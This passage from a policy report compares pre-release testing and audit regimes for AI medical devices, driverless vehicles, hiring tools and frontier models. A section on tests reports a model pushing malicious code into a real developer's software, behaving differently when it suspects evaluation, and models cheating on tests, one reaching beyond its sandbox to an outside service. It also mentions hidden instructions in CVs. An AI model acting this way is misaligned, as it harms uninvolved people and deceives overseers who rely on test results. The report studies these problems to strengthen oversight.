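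But a reviewer can judge only the evidence in the file, and even good evidence may not show how useful a device will be in ordinary practice. Suppose the triage tool detects 95% of bleeds and correctly leaves 90% of other scans unflagged. The developer tests it on 1,000 stored scans, half of them with bleeds. It flags 475 scans correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 90% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same tool flags 19 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about 16% of its alerts are right. Radiologists may start to ignore the alerts, even though the tool is as accurate on scans with and without bleeds as it was in the developer's test.

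Studies in real clinics can reveal problems of this kind. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive about a Duke University team that had cardiologists use an algorithm for detecting heart failure. The team learned that it needed to improve the user interface, which it could not have discovered from stored records.

Review before sale therefore addresses the problem of developers that test their devices badly or not at all. It does not establish whether a well-tested device helps patients unless the regulator asks for evidence of this, which the FDA usually does not do for a 510(k) clearance.

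### The case for faster clearance and later monitoring

Requiring a trial for every device would also do harm. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, and many of them, such as software that removes noise from images, affect survival too indirectly for a trial to measure. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that regulation is keeping useful tools from patients. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. The company would profit from faster clearance, and low use could have other causes, such as cost or doctors' doubts. Still, delaying a triage tool that works also harms patients.

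Supporters of the petition expected radiologists to notice when a tool went wrong, but the FDA replied that radiologists often cannot. If software marks a spot on a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist may need biopsy results to know whether the software was right. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, and RSNA, a radiologists' society, called the proposed exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

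Recalls in the first year show that companies and users find faults after sale, but also that those faults got past review. Repairs can be slow. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the recalls they studied were still unresolved when their study ended, some after more than three years. They suggest clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirmatory data. The triage tool could then reach hospitals quickly, but its developer would have to show within a set time that patients with bleeds got treatment sooner.

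Generative AI makes the choice more pressing, because nobody can test every answer a language model might give. The FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August 2026. Covington reports that the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. The paper would scale the evidence required to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

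The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device even if another company had built the underlying model. That company could voluntarily file information about its model with the FDA and give device makers permission to refer to it. This might ease the problem that makers of AI hiring tools face in the EU, where the model's developer does not have to give them its test results. But the device maker might still not see the information, because it would go to the FDA.

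The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page stresses that the paper changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part approach to risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. Covington expects formal guidance on generative AI to take months or years, and until then developers will have to infer the agency's standards from the devices it clears.

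## Automated vehicles: safety cases and audited safety management

Before selling a driverless vehicle in the EU, a developer must persuade a public authority that it has analysed how the vehicle could fail and dealt with the dangers. Few other AI rules come as close to making a documented failure analysis a condition of sale. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved similar rules for much of the world. The United States still lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

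These rules cover automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving under stated conditions, called the operational design domain. A robotaxi's domain might be certain city streets, at up to 50 km/h, without snow.

### Why the EU AI Act leaves vehicles to other rules

Cars are among the products the AI Act leaves to sector law. EU vehicle law already requires type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle model before sale. The Act's conformity assessment would have added a second procedure.

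The Act still has an indirect effect. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements, such as those on risk management and robustness, but it need not consider the Act's conformity assessment.

The EU's main rules on driverless vehicles are older than the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in a parking facility. The Commission has since amended it, but the 2022 text already contained the main elements of the new UN rules.

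### The UN rules and their legal status

The first binding international rule, UN Regulation 157, dates from 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a driver stands ready to take over. At first it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

The rules approved in June 2026 also cover vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the rules' supporters. The rules are set out in two texts with similar content because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

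**The UN Regulation**, numbered 185 in draft, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. That period runs until the end of January 2027, whereas UN News expected a wait of about a month.

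**The Global Technical Regulation** falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the adoption process in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A vote in favour establishes the regulation, but each country then decides how much of it to adopt. A country that cannot adopt it must explain why in writing.

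China has already published a compulsory national standard. Its delegate said the standard was based on the global draft, with more detailed provisions added. The Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

### The audited safety management system

The developer must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning the procedures, training and tools it uses to manage safety from design until the vehicle is scrapped. Under the EU regulation, the system includes procedures for testing, tracking failures and releasing software. The developer must make suitable arrangements for its suppliers to follow similar procedures, and it must arrange regular independent audits of its own processes.

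The approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, then audits the system. The auditors must be competent in the engineering standards ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faulty components, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but handles a situation incorrectly.

If the developer passes the audit, it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check again at any time. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major faults that the developer does not immediately address, and the developer may then also lose its approval for the vehicle. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools do not carry this consequence.

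### What the safety case must show

A well-run company can still build a dangerous vehicle, so the developer also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle itself is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the centre of the UN approach, which is not based on a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks.

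Road tests alone could not provide enough evidence. In a footnote to the EU regulation, the Commission suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. If a vehicle caused deaths at that rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours would be *e*<sup>−*T*/10,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5% at about 30 million hours. A developer would therefore need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicle met the limit. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 20 hours a day would take just over four years, and a major software update might make the early results irrelevant.

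The EU regulation calls the central document a "safety concept". The developer must support it with an analysis that covers:

- hazards, traced both from possible accidents back to the design and from the design forward to possible accidents;
- foreseeable misuse and mistakes by passengers, operators and other road users, and deliberate tampering;
- rare situations, such as low sun that blinds a camera, including conditions more extreme than any in the developer's records;
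- failures outside the vehicle, such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator.

The regulation lists failure mode and effects analysis and system-theoretic process analysis as suitable methods, but allows similar ones. The developer may keep the detailed analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it.

The developer sets the acceptance criteria, as under the AI Act, but it must show that the vehicle poses no more risk than human-driven vehicles in similar service, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A developer whose robotaxis prevented many motorway collisions could not use that record to justify their hitting more cyclists than human drivers do.

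In countries with type approval, the authority can reject the safety case and keep the vehicle off the market. The EU regulation requires the authority to spot-check whether the argument is logical, whether the developer put it into practice and whether the tests cover enough situations. Because the authority does not check every claim, it can miss a weak one. The developer remains responsible for safety after approval.

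The UN draft also called for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, objected that the draft did not specify the reviewers' qualifications or whether they must come from outside the company. It wanted the rules to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. Such reviewers would know the system well, but their employer would still have an interest in launching it.

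### A worked example: pedestrians at night

Suppose a robotaxi developer claims that its vehicle, driving at up to 50 km/h at night, will not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view.

The EU regulation gives a formula for how much warning a vehicle needs to avoid someone who enters its path. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2 seconds. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts and another 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the result is 1.41 seconds. The vehicle would cover 19.5 metres in that time at constant speed, so it must recognise the danger from at least that far away.

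The developer divides its claim into three parts. The evidence and objections in the table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects pedestrians at least 35 metres away at night | 400 track runs with dummies, without a miss | Only 12 runs combined dark clothing with rain |
| It stops within 20 metres from 50 km/h | Braking tests on dry and wet roads | All the wet tests used new tyres |
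| It slows down when its sensors are dirty | Simulations of dirt on the sensors | Nobody compared the simulated dirt with real dirt |

The objection about dark clothing is the most serious. With no misses in 400 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.75% for the mix of conditions it tested. But with no misses in 12 runs in rain with dark clothing, the miss rate in those conditions could still be as high as 22%, because a vehicle that missed 22% of pedestrians would have about a 5% chance of passing all 12.

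The assessor might also ask about pedestrians who do not look like the test dummies. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Its software had detected her but kept reclassifying her.

The developer could run several hundred more tests in rain, remove rainy nights from the vehicle's operational design domain, or limit its speed in those conditions to 30 km/h, at which the formula requires only about 8 metres of warning. A general statement that the vehicle "detects pedestrians reliably" would not have exposed the gap.

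### Track and road tests

The EU authority must carry out or witness tests on a track and on the road, and the developer cannot replace them with simulation. Some of these tests have specific pass marks. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the vehicle must slow down by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

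The authority varies the speed, the target and the curve of the road, so the developer cannot tune the vehicle to one known test. It also simulates faults in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. This is adversarial testing in the broad sense, although the regulation does not call it that. A separate UN regulation covers protection against hackers.

The draft UN Global Technical Regulation that the Alliance commented on lets each country decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests. The Alliance suggested that auditing the manufacturer's tests could be less burdensome. An audit can show whether the company did what it reported, but a new test can also reveal a situation the company never considered.

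### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the developer must collect data on safety incidents, report relevant ones to the authorities and correct problems. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures, along with the time, place and software version. Investigators can use the version to check whether other vehicles run the same faulty software.

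The UN draft requires prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance objected to using "medical attention" as the injury threshold because it could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. A low threshold creates paperwork, but reports of minor collisions can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A software error can affect every vehicle that has the update, unlike a human driver's mistake, which affects one car.

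### The United States: self-certification and crash reports

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the vehicles first. Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none of them tests whether an automated system can drive. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but usually only after the vehicle is on the road.

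States fill part of the gap by deciding who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes states as the main regulators of how these vehicles operate, because there is no unified federal framework for certifying them.

The main federal safeguard specific to automated driving is a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports the order but also wants companies to report how far their vehicles drive, because ten crashes in 100,000 miles would otherwise look the same as ten in 10 million miles. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to continue collecting the reports for three years, with lighter requirements that focus on critical safety information.

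Other federal changes in 2026 have mostly removed obstacles to automated vehicles. In March, NHTSA proposed no longer requiring vehicles without manual controls to display the selected gear. On 31 July, it began work on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

US support for the UN rules has therefore not created a duty for American developers. The Alliance argues that NHTSA lacks the legal power and technical capacity to approve safety cases before release, and that long reviews would delay technology that could save lives. It would accept a duty to write a safety case, which NHTSA could check through document reviews and audits. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

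### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone may use it as self-driving in Great Britain. To be authorised, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall.

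Each authorised vehicle has a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The government can fine the company, order it to correct problems, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information that the law requires.

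The Act leaves most details, including what evidence a developer must submit, to later regulations. The government planned to launch the full system in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how strictly it will judge applications.

### What each system would have caught: Cruise in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries.

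Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. It no longer detected the person, so it carried out a manoeuvre meant to clear the road. An attentive human driver would have known that something was wrong and remained stopped.

No US federal standard covered what an automated system does after a crash, so federal rules could not have caught the fault before release. California had licensed the vehicles, but relied mainly on Cruise's own certification of its tests. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Crash reporting also depended on the company's honesty. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

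An assessment under the EU regulation might have caught the flaw in Cruise's design. The hazard analysis must cover situations in which the vehicle misunderstands its surroundings, and an assessor could have asked what the vehicle does when it does not know what it has hit. But the minimum list of collision tests includes only pedestrians who are standing, walking or swerving, and none lying under the car. Under the 2022 text, a vehicle must stop after an accident and then aim for a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which can mean moving to a safer place, so Cruise's design could have appeared to comply.

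The UN draft, as quoted by the Alliance, required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". This rule would have made the fault easier to find, because an assessor could have seen from the design documents that Cruise's vehicle broke it. The Alliance objected that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A vehicle stopped on a fast road is also a danger, but the crash shows why a vehicle should move only with good evidence that nobody is underneath it.

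The UK Act would have required authorisation, but an assessor might or might not have found the fault, depending on the detailed requirements. The Act's clearest advantage is that a company that left the dragging out of a compulsory report could be prosecuted under the Act itself.

### What carries over to hiring and credit tools

Several parts of the system would suit a hiring tool. Its developer could define an operational design domain, such as office jobs and typed CVs in English, and send everything else to a recruiter. An authority could audit how the developer finds and corrects faults, and withdraw the developer's certificate if this work stopped. An assessor could also test the tool on CVs that the developer had never seen, just as vehicle authorities vary the speed and the target in their tests.

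The argument about pedestrians would be harder to reproduce for hiring or lending systems. Driving is a bounded task, and a collision is a visible failure that engineers can trace to a detection distance or a braking time. An employer that rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job. Similarly, a lender sees which borrowers default, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

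Vehicle assessors can also draw on an established discipline. ISO 26262 was first published in 2011, when carmakers already had long experience of analysing component failures. Assessors of hiring and credit tools have statistical tests for discrimination, but no comparable body of practice for deciding whether a whole tool is safe enough.

The difference is smaller for pass marks. Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about much else, but both complain that the UN draft does not say how to measure a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A "competent and careful recruiter" would be even harder to define, because recruiters disagree about who the best applicant is.

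A developer could meet the vehicle standard of proof for narrower claims about a hiring tool. For example, it could measure whether hidden instructions in a CV change the ranking, because that question is bounded. It could not prove in the same way that the tool picks the right people.

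## The case for and against requiring more testing and audit

Makers of driverless vehicles in the EU, and of most AI medical devices in the United States, must satisfy a public authority before release, but developers of hiring and credit tools mostly assess their own products. Supporters of stricter rules want outside checks on these tools and on the most capable general-purpose models. Opponents doubt that the benefit would justify the cost, that enough good auditors exist, and that today's tests are reliable enough to base a law on.

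### When developers judge themselves

A developer that assesses its own system has a commercial interest in passing it, and often nobody else sees the evidence. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper by Berendt, Danos and colleagues for Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, argues that the EU's reliance on self-assessment contradicts basic principles of independent oversight.

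Berendt and colleagues' better example is a system that the city of Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Outsiders exposed the problem after internal checks had failed to find or disclose it. The other example, the hiring software company Workday, is weaker. In 2025 a court allowed applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim as a group, but it did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated. Berendt and colleagues treat the decision as confirming that the software disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability.

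Even the Rotterdam case shows only that self-assessment can fail. The outsiders examined a system that the city had already used on real people, so their work does not show that an audit before release would have succeeded.

Berendt and colleagues want the German government to push for five changes:

- compulsory outside audits of all high-risk systems, before as well as after release;
- public money for trial audits in which affected people take part;
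- repeated audits, with a central register of the results;
- funding for organisations that help people complain about AI systems;
- a stronger role for academics and civil society in writing technical standards.

The first change would not need a new law, since the Commission can already extend the notified-body procedure to uses such as hiring. Article 43(6) also lets the Commission apply only "parts" of the procedure. It could start, for example, by having notified bodies examine a hiring tool's test results but not the company's whole quality management system.

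Involving affected people could change what auditors look for. For example, someone who spent years caring for a relative would probably think to check how a hiring tool treats gaps in a CV. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from compulsory audits, but this does not make the argument about self-assessment wrong.

### What outside reviewers have found

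Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an independent audit of this system by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. An EU research project funded the audit. Eticas analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

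Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaps appeared when Eticas separated the vacancies by type.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
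| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

No one aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although people in this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

Eticas could not determine what caused the gaps. TalentClue's matching method was secret even from Barcelona Activa, and nobody had recorded which search terms the agency's staff used. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, so differences in experience might explain part of the result. A law requiring such audits would have to give the auditor access to the software vendor as well as to the organisation using the tool.

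Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York City requires would have passed the system. That would be true of an audit that looked only at who was hired, but New York's rules measure whom the tool selects. In 2017, women were shortlisted at a rate about 6.5 percentage points below men's, so an audit of that year's shortlists would have shown a large gap. By 2022, the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points, so the conclusion of a single audit could have depended on its date.

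Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in a frontier developer's safety argument. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

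Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the agreement matters. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, even if the safeguards do not weaken. An audit that checked only whether the risk was low would have recorded a pass without recording the reason.

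Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Yet they describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because it relied on that one document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

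Wider access led METR to a more specific disagreement with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold in July.

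Reviews can also improve a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published this review in May, then issued an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

Barcelona Activa and Anthropic both agreed to cooperate, but organisations with more to hide might refuse. A legal duty would cover those organisations too. However, a company required to admit an auditor may share less than one that invited the auditor, unless the law also specifies what the auditor may see.

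### What it would cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would cost the developer another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value.

A company without a quality management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. All these estimates predate the final Act and the spread of products built on large language models. Hiring an expert team to attack an AI agent for several weeks would probably cost much more than €7,500.

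The fixed cost of an audit is hardest on small developers. If an audit costs €7,500, that is €15 per customer for a company with 500 customers and €2,500 per customer for a start-up with three. A rule meant to protect job applicants could therefore leave the market to a few large vendors, whose mistakes would affect more people. Public subsidies or a lighter audit for tools with few users would reduce this effect.

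Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She calls the changes in the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time. Her criticism of the delay is reasonable, since a company that could not afford to comply in 2026 may still be unable to in 2027. But the amendment also narrowed the high-risk category and simplified some of the paperwork.

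The complaint about excessive burdens is also a stronger argument against paperwork than against outside tests. A regulator could require less paperwork and more outside testing. An assessor would learn more about a hiring tool's resistance to attack by feeding it 500 manipulated CVs than by reading another written procedure.

### Too few auditors, and auditors who need clients

Notified bodies for medical devices already expect bottlenecks under the AI Act, and compulsory audits of every hiring and credit tool would add to the delays. Overloaded auditors also have an incentive to check documents, which takes less time than running tests. Some of New York City's bias audits used randomly generated scores, so even a compulsory outside audit can fail to show whether a tool is biased.

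The danger is greater when the company being audited pays the auditor. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an organisation designated to check products under EU law). In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. In response, the EU kept outside checks but made them harder to evade by requiring surprise audits in its new medical device law.

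Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they audit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". In accounting, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

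METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports before and after Gyges wrote, which suggests that these social ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority still stands, because METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything. Social ties will be hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. A law could require auditors to disclose their ties and bar those with the closest ties, but barring everyone with ties might exclude most of the experts.

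### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-funded and independent auditor needs tests that work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence.

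Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluators rely mainly on a model's written reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing that suspicion.

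Better test scores are hard to interpret because they could come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5 did.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of a real developer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

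Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A regulator could likewise block a release when a system fails a test, without treating a pass as sufficient for approval.

High scores on tests of ability can mislead too. UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. If a model cheated successfully and nobody noticed, its score would overstate its skill at the task.

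Most of this evidence concerns frontier models working as agents. It is a weaker objection to testing a hiring tool, because a tester can submit CVs that look like real ones. If instructions hidden in a CV change the ranking, the tester has found a weakness whether or not the model detected the test.

### Results that do not transfer, and thresholds nobody agrees on

A test result may not apply outside the test for more ordinary reasons. Owotogbe and colleagues found that robustness tests differ in the attacks they try, the severity of those attacks, the data and metrics they use, and the criteria for passing. Suppose two hiring tools each resist 95% of the attacks in their developers' tests. If one developer put the attacker's instructions in plain view and the other hid them in a scanned image, the tools may not be equally secure.

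Owotogbe and colleagues also warn that making a system more robust can make it less accurate or less fair. For example, a filter that deletes suspicious instructions from CVs might remove half the work history of an applicant who studies attacks that use such instructions. A rule that set a pass mark only for security would encourage developers to accept such errors.

Researchers have not settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

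The companies acknowledge some of these limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. A law that required only fixed tests would leave out the evidence from monitoring and adversarial audits.

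### Rules that could work with imperfect tests

These weaknesses are good reasons not to treat a single score as proof of safety. Not all of them are reasons against requiring evidence, because a law can require evidence that takes the tests' limits into account.

| Problem | Rule that it undermines | Rule that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise the test | A good result is enough for release | A bad result blocks release, and evaluators also see the model's reasoning and records of real use |
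| Results do not transfer | One certificate covers every use | The developer tests the intended use and repeats the tests after release |
| Nobody agrees on a threshold | The law sets a permanent pass mark | The developer sets a limit in advance and an outsider can reject it |
| Auditors are scarce | Every system needs a full audit at once | Audits begin with the systems that could do most harm |

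Cotra thinks outside reviewers can be valuable despite her doubts about the science. She wants developers to make their evidence about risk transparent, because standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on private judgment. Publishing the evidence would also let other researchers find mistakes that a company's chosen auditor missed. Details that would help an attacker are less suitable for publication, but a company could show them to an auditor or regulator in confidence.

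Galdón-Clavell proposes combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring, and letting each organisation choose and justify its own method of evaluation. This would allow for differences between fields such as hiring and medicine. But a developer could choose a measure that makes its system look good, so someone outside the company would need the power to reject the justification.

Professionals may agree on what an audit should cover before they agree on what counts as passing. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so the survey does not show that audits based on them would find more faults.

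### Grading the audit itself

If a law requires "an independent audit" without further detail, a developer could comply with anything from a brief reading of documents to months of work inside the company. METR had very different access to Anthropic's data in its October and November reviews, yet a headline saying that METR agreed the risk was low would be accurate for both.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification, which would make this difference visible. A law could require one of these levels and raise the requirement as methods improve, instead of waiting until the highest level is feasible.

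Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence instead, from 0 to 3 on three scales. The table shows two of them.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | How far one can trust the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation reviews its own work | The AI system gives its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line does the review | The AI system cannot alter the logs, but its provider can |
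| 2 | The organisation pays a separate auditor | Nobody can secretly alter the records later, because an outsider holds proof of their contents |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | Protected hardware also prevents anyone from fabricating the records in the first place |

The remaining scale applies when an AI system helps with the audit, and measures how many components it shares with the system under review. Two systems built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, both miss 4% of faults if their errors are uncorrelated and 12% if *ρ* is 0.5. If *ρ* is 1, both miss 20%, and the second system catches no faults that the first missed.

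Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If the correlation between them is *ρ*, a group of *n* auditors is equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to less than two. Anthropic's report includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the company's own family of models. That review would rank low for independence because Claude shares components with the model being assessed, which a human reviewer does not.

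An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a developer pays an outside firm (2) and people do the checking (3) using the developer's ordinary logs (1), the audit gets a 1. This prevents a company from advertising a famous auditor who saw only records it could have altered. But the rule hides progress, because replacing an internal team with an outside firm would not raise the overall grade until the logs improved.

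An audit can get a high grade without being useful. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit would produce "well-attested irrelevance". They also want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. In Barcelona, TalentClue returned the candidates who matched a search, but nobody recorded whom it had excluded, and tamper-proof storage would not have supplied that missing information.

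The United Kingdom is trying to raise the quality of auditors. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified weak quality control, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles. It planned to convene a group to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for auditors, and guidance on the information they should receive. These would be first steps towards certifying or registering individual professionals. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

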